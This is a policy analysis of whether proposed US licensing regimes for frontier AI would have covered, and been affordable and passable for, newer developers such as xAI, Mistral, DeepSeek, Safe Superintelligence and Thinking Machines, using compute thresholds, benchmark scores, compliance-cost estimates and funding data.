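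The order could still be wrong. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok-3 without saying how much computing power it had used, and Epoch AI gives only a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI also estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but labels that figure speculative. xAI would have been the only company needing a licence for a few months at most.

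xAI would have had to apply well before February 2025, because the compute licence requires permission to train. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s need about four and a half months for 4.6 × 10^26 operations. That puts the start of training around autumn 2024, and the application some time before that.

A threshold that applies to one company can soon apply to many. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 models if investment levelled off to about 80 if it boomed. Epoch counted training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would count once, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, whereas a regulator that approved releases would have had two applications.

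Epoch AI's projection assumed that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, the record would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but Epoch was then still listing Grok-4 as the largest known run. Either growth slowed or companies stopped revealing enough for anyone to estimate the size of their runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* supports the view that growth slowed. It describes companies putting their computing power into experiments and more efficient methods before committing to another huge run. If that pause lasts, a compute licence with a fixed threshold would cover fewer entrants than Epoch expected. Otherwise, as Epoch advises, a regulator would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold.

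### When the entrants caught up with GPT-4

The capability licence would have covered a very different set of companies, because DeepSeek and Mistral reached GPT-4's level without using anything near 10^26 FLOP to train a model. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is a reasonable first comparison with the original GPT-4 because nearly every developer reported a score on it. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4.

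xAI conceded that Grok-1 was behind GPT-4. Grok-1.5 came closer in March 2024, with 81.3%, and actually did better than the original GPT-4 on a common coding test. Grok-2 went past it in August 2024 with 87.5%. xAI would therefore have needed a capability licence by August 2024, and a strict official might have asked for one in March.

It is harder to say whether Mistral would have needed a licence. Mistral Large scored 81.2% in February 2024, when the company ranked it behind GPT-4. Mistral Large 2 scored 84.0% in July, still slightly below the original GPT-4 on this exam, but it was far better at writing code, and Mistral was by then comparing it with newer OpenAI models. An official looking at a range of tests would probably have decided that Mistral Large 2 needed a licence. Mistral could have disputed that decision, and under the senators' framework nobody could have predicted the outcome.

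DeepSeek would more clearly have needed a licence, for V3, which it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the model a score of 88.5% and describes it as comparable to GPT-4o, a later and better OpenAI model than the original GPT-4. Thinking Machines would have reached the licensing threshold with Inkling in July 2026, when models better than the original GPT-4 had been common for two years.

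Developers published all of these scores for their own models, at a time when a high score was good advertising. Under a capability licence, a high score would also have led to an audit. Some companies might then have published fewer or lower scores, so an agency would have needed to run the tests itself.

### Why less computing power can produce an equally good model

DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 21 months later with much less computing power. *Compute-intensive models* puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% confidence range from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. V3 needed about a fifth of the middle figure, and even the top estimate for V3 is below the bottom of GPT-4's range.

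Better methods explain part of this. A mixture of experts lets a model store a lot of knowledge while doing relatively little arithmetic per token. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one, and found that this improved the model's scores. Doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers made training faster and cheaper but didn't reduce the number of operations. A company can therefore cut its training costs considerably without moving further below a threshold that counts operations.

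The other part is the further training that improves a model after *pretraining*, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. This later training includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems and is rewarded for good answers. From about September 2024, developers learned to use this to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get a similar result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. Epoch calls this a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies between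 tests.

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP of extra training, roughly 13% of the compute used to train V3. R1 came close to the best American systems, but a regulator relying on a 10^26 FLOP threshold would not have looked at it.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown since then. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok-4 as for Grok-3. A law that counted only pretraining would miss a growing share of the total, so the compute licence has to count both stages.

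It is less obvious how to treat training data generated by other models. DeepSeek improved V3 with answers from one of its own R1-series reasoning models, and Thinking Machines used data from other companies' models for Inkling. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model should include the computing power that went into a larger model that produced its training data. If it should, Inkling's total could be much more than 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Thinking Machines might be unable to calculate it, because other companies trained the models it drew on. Earlier research and trial runs raise a similar problem. The usual FLOP totals leave them out, as does DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for V3, which covers only the official training.

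A regulator also cannot reliably work out a model's training compute from its performance. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of models from their benchmark scores, and the estimates differed from the known totals by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an efficient model from 2024, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An agency that used this method to check on secretive companies would tend to suspect the most efficient ones of hiding large training runs.

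A compute threshold most benefits entrants without huge budgets, because they don't need a licence as long as they find cheaper ways to reach the frontier. This works well if the government wants to leave room for newcomers, but not if it wants to review every model that could help someone build a weapon, because DeepSeek would not have needed a licence.

### A company with nothing to release

Safe Superintelligence had released no model by late October 2026, so it would not have needed a capability licence, but it could have been training and using a model far more capable than GPT-4 in private. Anderljung and colleagues had this kind of company in mind when they suggested that a development licence might also be needed.

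The tiered permit would almost certainly have applied to Safe Superintelligence. At the price that DeepSeek gives for V3, renting the computing power for 10^24 FLOP costs between $1 million and $2 million, which is a small experiment for a company that has raised billions of dollars. Probably within a year or so of its founding in June 2024, the company would have had to register its training plans and test its models every month. If one of those models scored 80% on a listed benchmark, the company would have had to stop and apply for permits.

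Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence knows whether the compute licence would have applied to it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-4 cost about $490 million, which works out at around $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. Safe Superintelligence could have afforded that, but it might have spent its money on many smaller experiments instead. A development licence also depends on companies being honest about work that nobody else can see, unless the regulator can get information from the owners of the data centres. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on suppliers of computing power as well as on developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

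### Revenue thresholds

Recent state laws include a revenue test meant to protect small companies. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. None of them requires a licence, but developers must publish information and report serious incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the states use the revenue test only to identify "large frontier developers", which have extra duties such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In California the threshold is $500 million a year. A developer with less revenue whose model exceeds 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report about each new model.

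The draft federal bill from Obernolte and Trahan goes further and would exempt developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less from all frontier duties.

If the compute licence had a similar exemption, Safe Superintelligence would benefit most among the five entrants. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a company with nothing to sell could train a model of any size without a licence. Mistral, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines wouldn't need the exemption, because they were below 10^26. xAI probably wouldn't have qualified for California's version, even in its early days, because the law includes the revenue of companies under common control. Musk also controlled X (formerly Twitter), whose revenue was in the billions.

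A revenue test would make more difference to the capability licence. Mistral's revenue was far below $500 million when it released Mistral Large 2, so it could have sold the model without an audit until its business had grown. This would address much of the worry about start-ups, since the rules would apply to a company only after it had found customers. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A model that can help somebody make a weapon is just as dangerous when its developer has little revenue, and the test would exempt Safe Superintelligence, the only company on the list that says it is building superintelligence and nothing else.

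### Training in Paris and Hangzhou

DeepSeek trains in China, so it would not have needed an American development licence. Mistral would have needed one if it had rented computers in the United States, but it could have trained in France or anywhere else instead. The tiered permit's registration, monthly tests and training permits would not have applied to DeepSeek's training in Hangzhou either, even though V3 used well over 10^24 FLOP.

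A deployment licence covers more companies because it depends on where the customers are. Without one, Mistral couldn't lawfully have sold its models to American companies, and Microsoft couldn't have offered them to American users of its Azure cloud service. The same would have been true of DeepSeek. In January 2025 the DeepSeek app became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and Microsoft added R1 to Azure within ten days of its release. The government could have prevented both by dealing with Apple and Microsoft, without DeepSeek's cooperation. It could also have told Hugging Face, the American company that hosts many open-weight models, to take down the model files.

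Downloads are much harder to control. V3's weights take up roughly 700 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary hard drive, and DeepSeek could have published them on a server outside the United States. Large businesses would probably have obeyed the law and not used the model. Running a model of this size takes a set of expensive chips, so a company that served it to thousands of customers would have been fairly easy to find, though hobbyists, researchers and criminals would have been harder.

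The tiered permit goes further, since it requires a separate permit to possess the weights of a high-concern model. An American company that downloaded V3 without one would have broken the law even if it never offered the model to anyone, though the agency would have had to discover the copy to enforce the rule.

This could have hurt other entrants. Thinking Machines offers other companies' models through Tinker, and it might have been unable to offer those whose makers had no American licence, even though it hadn't trained anything large enough to need a licence itself. It is unclear from the test cases who would have had to apply. DeepSeek might not have applied, and an American start-up that wanted to use its model would have had trouble producing the evidence about how DeepSeek had trained it.

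If refused a licence, DeepSeek and Mistral would therefore have lost their American customers, but neither company would have closed. DeepSeek had a home market and money from a hedge fund, and Mistral had customers in Europe. American users would have had fewer suppliers, which is a concern for competition in the United States, but both companies would probably still have reached the frontier or come close to it.

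### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

Mistral did face the prospect of regulation at home, and in the autumn of 2023, when it was about six months old, it campaigned against binding rules for foundation models in the European Union's AI Act. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, made the same case to politicians. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

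They didn't get everything they wanted, because in December the negotiators agreed on duties for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models have to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. They don't need permission to release a model, and CSIS notes that the Act doesn't require outside evaluations either. The Act is therefore closer to a reporting regime than a licensing one, although companies that break the rules can face large fines.

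Mistral had good reason to care about the threshold. Less than three months after the deal, it released Mistral Large, which by Epoch's estimate took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch labels its confidence in that estimate "likely", so the model could easily have been on either side of the threshold, but Mistral Large 2 was probably above it. The campaign shows that a promising entrant saw rules of this kind as a serious threat, but not that the rules would have stopped it. Mistral stayed in Paris and went on training larger models after the Act became law.

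The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so it also applies to Grok-3 and Inkling. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's V4-Pro may be over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The formula gives 9.4 × 10^24 for 32 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek says only that it used "more than" that number. At 35 trillion, the model would have crossed the threshold. If the estimate from chip hours were about 40% higher than the formula, as it was for V3, V4-Pro would also be over, at 1.3 × 10^25. The Commission doesn't have to settle this, because it can also designate a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk. An American compute licence with the same power could have covered DeepSeek's models too, at least when the company released them in the United States.

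By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and another 22 that it couldn't confidently rule out. If Congress had required a licence above that threshold, the requirement would have covered Mistral from 2024, xAI from Grok-2, and Thinking Machines from its first large model.

### Whether American entrants could have left

An American company might have avoided a development licence by training abroad. A start-up like Thinking Machines could have rented computers in another country without asking its researchers to leave San Francisco. xAI would have found it harder, because its plan depended on putting 100,000 chips in one place very quickly, and it had found a building and a power supply for them in Memphis. It might have found another site in Canada or the Gulf, but that would probably have delayed it by months.

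Training abroad would also have exempted xAI only from the application to train. The compute licence and the tiered permit both require a second approval before release, which applies to anyone who sells to Americans. xAI's main outlet was X, which had a large American audience, so xAI would still have had to apply for approval to release its models unless it gave up its home market.

Safe Superintelligence is again the exception. It had the most ambitious goal of the five entrants, but it could have avoided licensing most easily. It already had an office in Tel Aviv and no customers to lose, so if it had trained its models in Israel, it could have avoided all three licences until it had something to release.

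Congress could have closed this gap by requiring American companies to get a licence wherever they trained their models. The government can also put pressure on a company that leaves, because it controls the export of advanced chips and has started to use similar powers over models. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A founder who moved abroad to avoid a licence would have had to consider that the government might use such powers.

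### When each licence would first have applied

Grok-1 doesn't count in the table, because xAI released it before the test date and all three licences exempt it. The dates for the tiered permit are based on the assumption that the bill's benchmarks were about as hard as MMLU, on which Mistral Large and Grok-1.5 scored just over 80%.

| Company | Capability licence | Compute licence | Tiered permit |
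|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | August 2024, to release Grok-2; possibly March 2024, for Grok-1.5 | Around autumn 2024, to train Grok-3; again in February 2025, to release it | Early 2024, to register Grok-1.5 (Grok-1 was exempt); permits by March 2024 |
| Mistral AI | July 2024, to release Mistral Large 2; possibly February 2024, for Mistral Large | Not by November 2026 | February 2024, to release Mistral Large; nothing for training outside the United States |
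| DeepSeek | December 2024, to release V3 | Not by mid-2026 | December 2024 at the latest, to release V3; nothing for training in China |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not by late October 2026 | Unknown; only if it trained above 10^26 FLOP in the United States | Probably 2024 or 2025, to register its first large training run in the United States |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2026, to release Inkling | Not for Inkling | Before it trained Inkling, so probably late 2025 or early 2026; permits by July 2026 |

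## Whether they could have paid for a licence

All five entrants could probably have paid for a licence. It would plausibly have cost about $1.5 million to $40 million a year, and each company had raised at least $500 million or had a wealthy owner by the time it needed permission. The answer would change if the law had required companies to protect their models from foreign intelligence services, which could cost far more. It might also change if fear of a refusal had led investors to put in less money.

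### Estimates for similar laws

The best evidence on cost comes from laws that require some of the same work as a licence. The most detailed estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted strict rules for large models. The group estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for foundation models, which it chose because they were the strictest version under negotiation.

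The estimate for internal tests of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP assumes five extra people working for three months. Three are legal or operations staff on €200,000 a year, and two are researchers on about €425,000 who try to make the model misbehave. That comes to €362,500 for the three months. Each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the work by a third, so testing a model trained with 10^26 FLOP costs about €644,000.

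An outside evaluation adds €101,000 for the smaller model. This covers ten days of experts at $3,000 a day, staff to help them, and a flat fee of €30,000, and it allows for a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation. For the larger model, the evaluation takes three months and the chance of failing is 90%, which raises the cost to €410,000. Technical documentation and a quality management system cost another €360,000 whatever the model's size.

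The total is about €820,000 for a 10^24 model and €1.4 million for a 10^26 model. The Future Society calculates that these sums are 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment needed to build each model.

The percentages are so low partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips. A 10^24 FLOP model counts as a €61 million project, and GPT-4 as a €457 million one. By the same method, compliance for a model the size of Mistral Large would cost about €980,000. That is around 5% of Mistral's reported training bill of under €20 million, but only 0.42% of the investment The Future Society estimates for such a model. The Future Society justifies including the full price by saying that cloud companies often couldn't supply enough chips, so leading developers had to buy their own. That was true of xAI, but Mistral was able to rent chips.

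The estimate also leaves out the cost of protecting a model from theft, and the cost of work that the leading companies were already doing, such as safety tests. A new company would have to pay for that work too.

Other estimates for the AI Act look much higher. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the European Commission's figure of 6–10% on top of investment in high-risk AI systems, and warns that the true cost could be higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, and up to 17% on top of development costs. But high-risk systems include specialised products such as hiring software, where a fixed amount of paperwork takes up a large share of a small budget. Adding 17% to the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates Grok-4 cost to train would mean an extra $83 million. That is almost certainly too high, because buying more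 chips adds very little to the cost of the paperwork.

Official analyses of American laws are less helpful. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) estimates that the state justice department would spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants, but gives no figure for developers' costs. Supporters of the bill argued that its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) doesn't estimate what these would have cost developers. According to the California Assembly's *SB 53*, legislators dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents.

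Illinois adopted a law requiring yearly audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), so no developer has yet had to pay for one under that law.

In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, asked several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. The bill later changed, and a language model's guess is weak evidence about what compliance costs. Even so, at $500 an hour, a plausible price for outside lawyers,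 the highest first-year estimate comes to only about $1.4 million.

For comparison, the Commerce Department expected President Biden's reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade associations said this was far too low. The highest estimate in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) is $570,000 to $815,500 a year, from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, who may not have known much about training frontier models.

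### A budget for a licence

Getting a licence would probably cost more than complying with any of these laws, because the company would have to persuade an official as well as file a report. The budget below therefore includes permanent staff, ordinary security and fees. The figures are in millions of dollars a year, converted at $1.08 to the euro.

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
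| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.4 | 2 | 7 |
| Outside audit | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Security against criminals and insiders | 0.4 | 5 | 20 |
| Lawyers and documentation | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Fees | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **10** | **40** |

The low estimate for dangerous-capability tests is The Future Society's figure for one 10^24 model. The middle estimate covers employing the same five people for the whole year, at about $1.6 million, plus a small amount for computing power. The high estimate covers a team of twenty.

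*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) loosely estimates that a light audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 a year, a deeper one $1 million or more, and the most demanding several million. Auditors and developers currently negotiate each contract separately, without agreed criteria, so the first companies to need an audit might have paid more than this.

An audit also has costs beyond the auditor's fee. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that senior managers have to negotiate the terms, employees have to sit through interviews, and lawyers may have to supervise what the reviewers see. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so they burden small companies most. The paper also suggests ways to save money, such as making one employee responsible for dealing with the reviewers. The audit would matter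 even more under the Center for AI Policy's 2025 version of its bill, which bases permits on private audits.

The security figures assume that the company hires one, twelve or fifty security engineers at $400,000 a year each, including equipment. The low figure for lawyers and documentation is again The Future Society's. The middle figure is the top of Rinehart's range at $500 an hour, rounded up, and the high figure covers ten people at $400,000 each.

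Fees depend on who pays for the regulator. Under New York's amended RAISE Act, large developers share the regulator's costs (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). If five developers split the $2 million a year that California expects to spend on SB 53, each would pay $400,000. A licensing agency would need many more staff. If it cost $50 million a year and ten companies paid for it, each would pay $5 million. The low budget assumes that the agency waives the fee, as the tiered permit does for open-source applicants.

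The capability licence would probably cost about the middle figure. The tiered permit could cost closer to the high one, because it requires monthly tests and four separate permits. The budget leaves out the insurance that the agency could demand under the tiered permit, because it is hard to guess what an insurer would charge to cover a catastrophe. It also leaves out the cost of waiting for an answer, which could be larger than everything in the table.

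### How much money the entrants had

Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, about two months after its founding, and another €385 million in December. That December, xAI told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had raised $134.7 million of a planned $1 billion. It then announced funding rounds of $6 billion each in May and December 2024. Safe Superintelligence told Reuters in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion, when it had about ten employees. Thinking Machines announced in July 2025 that it had raised $2 billion.

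The next table shows each licence budget as a percentage of everything the company had publicly raised by that date. The companies had already spent some of this money, so the budgets would be a little higher as a percentage of what was left.

| Company and date | Raised by then | Low ($1.5m) | Middle ($10m) | High ($40m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, June 2023 | $113m | 1.3% | 8.8% | 35% |
| Mistral, December 2023 | $529m | 0.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
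| xAI, December 2023 | $135m | 1.1% | 7.4% | 30% |
| xAI, May 2024 | $6.1bn | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Safe Superintelligence, September 2024 | $1bn | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| Thinking Machines, July 2025 | $2bn | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

DeepSeek isn't in the table because it had no outside investors when it released V3 and R1. Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded the company. High-Flyer reportedly managed about $8 billion in early 2025. Most of that belonged to its clients, but even a 1% management fee would bring in $80 million a year. Liang told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but that the American ban on exporting advanced chips was.

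DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure, the usual reason people think the company was poor, leaves out salaries, the cost of buying the hardware, and earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours it took to train V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, though it used its own chips and paid no rent. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the later training that makes it more useful took 5,000.

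DeepSeek's hardware alone cost far more than the $5.6 million advertised for V3. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that all of DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, but this depends on how many chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer had, which neither has confirmed. A $10 million licence would have been nearly twice the advertised cost of V3, but a modest addition to what DeepSeek had to spend to develop the model.

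### Whether Mistral was the tightest case

A start-up that wants its money to last two years can spend half of it each year. Suppose that a licence causes serious difficulty when it takes up a fifth of that spending, or 10% of the money raised. This cut-off is arbitrary, but it gives a rough idea of how expensive the licence could get before each company had to give up something important:

- Mistral, June 2023: $11 million a year
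- xAI, December 2023: $13 million
- Mistral, December 2023: $53 million
- Safe Superintelligence, September 2024: $100 million
- Thinking Machines, July 2025: $200 million
- xAI, May 2024: about $600 million

On these numbers, Mistral in mid-2023 would have had the most difficulty paying for a licence. It could just have afforded the middle budget, but the high one would have taken more than a third of its money in the first year and might have forced it to choose between hiring lawyers and training a model.

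Mistral wouldn't have needed a licence at that point, though, even if the law had been in force. Its first model had about 7 billion parameters, and the company would have had to train it on some 23 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold in any of the three test cases. It was also far less capable than GPT-4. The model impressed people because it was so good for its size, and a few months later investors gave Mistral enough money to build much bigger ones. By July 2024, when Mistral would clearly have needed a capability licence, it had raised a further €600 million, some of it as debt.

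The tiered permit would have applied a few months sooner, when Mistral released Mistral Large in February 2024. A $10 million licence would have added nearly half to the reported cost of training the model, but Mistral could have paid for it because the company had about half a billion dollars by then.

xAI in early 2024 looks almost as tight as Mistral in mid-2023, since the tiered permit would have required it to register Grok-1.5 when it had disclosed only $135 million. But Musk was one of the richest people in the world and could have paid the bill himself. Within five months, investors had given xAI $6 billion.

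The company most at risk is therefore a start-up with about $100 million and no rich owner that needs a licence for its first model. None of the five had to start in that position, because either the thresholds would have allowed a cheap early model without a licence or investors supplied a billion dollars before the company had a model. If Congress had set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP, or counted any chatbot as a frontier model, Mistral might have needed a licence when it could least afford one.

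### Protection against foreign intelligence services

The budget above pays for defences against criminals and dishonest employees, but not for keeping a model's weights from a determined foreign government. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels. Level 5 is for a company that the world's best-equipped intelligence services have made a top priority. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), developers need special standards for AI data centres to reach this level, so a start-up can't reach it just by hiring more engineers.

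According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the effort would take perhaps five years of research and "massive investment". That is too vague to budget from, so this estimate assumes that protection at this level adds 10% to the cost of the hardware. xAI's 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each, so protection would add $300 million. That is half the amount that would have caused xAI serious difficulty in mid-2024.

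Most of the cost might be fixed, because every company needs the same research, guarded buildings and vetted staff. If it came to $200 million a year, xAI could still pay, but the cost would be at Thinking Machines' limit, twice Safe Superintelligence's limit, and nearly four times Mistral's limit at the end of 2023. Both figures are guesses, but they show that this one requirement could matter more than all the others put together.

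On the test date, however, a licence that required Level 5 would have stopped the incumbents too. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing Level 2 or reaching Level 3, though some might have started on Level 4. OpenAI and Google could not have bought Level 5 protection in January 2024 at any price. Their advantage would have come later, when they could pay for years of security work with revenue from existing products while new companies had to raise the money from investors.

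None of the three test cases specifies a security level. The compute licence requires enough security to protect the model from theft, but does not specify whether the thief is an amateur hacker or an intelligence agency. A regulator could make the licence many times more expensive by changing which of these companies must defend against.

Two things might have reduced the cost for entrants. A company that rented its chips could have shared the expense of a secure data centre with the other tenants. Companies that publish their weights, like Mistral and DeepSeek, only need to guard them until release.

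### Whether investors would have paid

So far, we have assumed that a licence requirement wouldn't have affected how much money the entrants raised. But investors might have given them less, or nothing, if they thought an official could block their products from sale. The best-known evidence on how regulation affects investment in technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

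Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. They attributed any fall in the EU relative to the United States to the GDPR, and found that the number of deals each week fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

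A 39.6% cut in funding would have hurt the entrants much more than the cost of a licence. Thinking Machines would have raised about $1.2 billion instead of $2 billion, a loss of almost $800 million, while even the high licence budget is $40 million a year. Mistral would have raised €296 million instead of €490 million across its two rounds in 2023. Both companies could still have paid for a licence, but they would have had less to spend on chips and researchers. xAI would have raised $3.6 billion in May 2024, and its 100,000 H100s would have cost most of that, so it might have built a smaller cluster and trained Grok-3 later.

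The fall in the number of deals suggests a different kind of loss, in which some companies find no investors at all. If that had happened to 17.6% of the entrants, it would have affected roughly one company out of five, but we can't tell from the study which one.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied market entry rather than funding, following 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because it's hard to predict which apps will succeed, some of the missing ones would probably have been good. It's reasonable to worry about the same loss among AI companies, since few people in 2023 would have expected a Chinese hedge fund to produce one of the best open-weight models.

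The GDPR also seems to have helped some large companies at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, the websites reduced their use of these suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones such as Google and Facebook, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising.

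**These numbers probably exaggerate what a frontier licence would have done to most start-ups.** The GDPR affects almost any company that handles personal data about people in Europe. Many apps are made by one person or a tiny company, who might quit over a few days of legal work. A frontier licence would have applied to a handful of companies that were already spending tens of millions of dollars on computing.

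The funding study also covers only the first months after the GDPR took effect, when investors may have been especially nervous. Some of the investment that European companies lost may have gone to American ones. If Congress had introduced a licence, American investors could similarly have moved their money to Paris, which would have hurt Thinking Machines and helped Mistral.

The GDPR studies could understate the effect in one respect, though, because a company can launch a product under the GDPR without a regulator's permission. Under a licensing regime, a company that was refused a licence could be left with nothing to sell. A venture capitalist willing to pay an extra $10 million in legal bills might still refuse to invest because of that risk.

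Mistral's own fundraising gives us a small test of how investors react to AI rules. Mistral announced its €385 million round within days of the political deal on the EU's AI Act in December 2023. The investors had presumably settled most of the terms before they knew the final text, but they did know that strict rules were likely. In September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, Mistral announced another €1.7 billion, in a round led by ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing chips. The prospect of regulation evidently didn't scare these investors away. (Since the Act isn't a licensing regime, they never had to worry about a refusal.)

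### Whether a licence could attract investors

Some investors might have liked a licensing regime, because if it kept out rivals, licensed companies could have charged more and been worth more. Venture capitalists already accept a similar condition in biotechnology, where they invest billions of dollars a year in companies that can't sell a drug until a regulator approves it. The Future Society argues that complying with the AI Act can improve a company's reputation and help it sell to other businesses. A licence might have done the same for Mistral and Thinking Machines, which both sell to businesses, because a bank that worries about untested models might prefer a licensed supplier.

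Biotechnology is an imperfect comparison because a successful drug company usually has a patent that stops others from selling the same drug for years, while a standards-based licence gives no such protection against new rivals.

An incumbent with a licence benefits as soon as its rivals are kept out, but investors in a new company have to put in their money before they know whether it will get a licence. Suppose that Safe Superintelligence would have been worth $5 billion without a licensing regime, and that under one it had a 20% chance of being refused a licence, which would have made it worthless. Investors would then have valued it at only $4 billion, unless getting a licence made it more valuable. To make up the difference, a licence would have had to raise the company's value by a quarter, to $6.25 billion.

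If the number of licence holders were not capped, a licence could raise the company's value that much by limiting rivals only if many other applicants failed. In that case, the investor would have good reason to think the chance of refusal was higher than 20%.

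## Whether they would have met the safety standards

xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek would probably all have failed a first licence application, judging by the safety work they had made public. Meta, an incumbent, might have failed too. The three entrants mostly lacked tests, documents and staff, which they could have paid for, so xAI at least would probably have got a licence on a later try. Open weights are a harder problem because a company can't enforce safeguards on a model that other people run on their own computers. A strict licence could therefore have stopped DeepSeek and Mistral from publishing their best models in the United States.

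### A checklist from the 2023 standards

The minimum standards that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, together with the senators' rule on reporting incidents, come down to five questions about an applicant:

1. Did it test the model for dangerous abilities before release?
2. Did outside experts test the model too?
3. Did it have a written policy for deciding, from the results, whether and how to release the model?
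4. Could it protect the model's weights from thieves?
5. Did it watch for harm after release and report serious incidents?

Like the senators' framework, the checklist has no pass mark. A strict official might want proof that the company's policy had once delayed a release.

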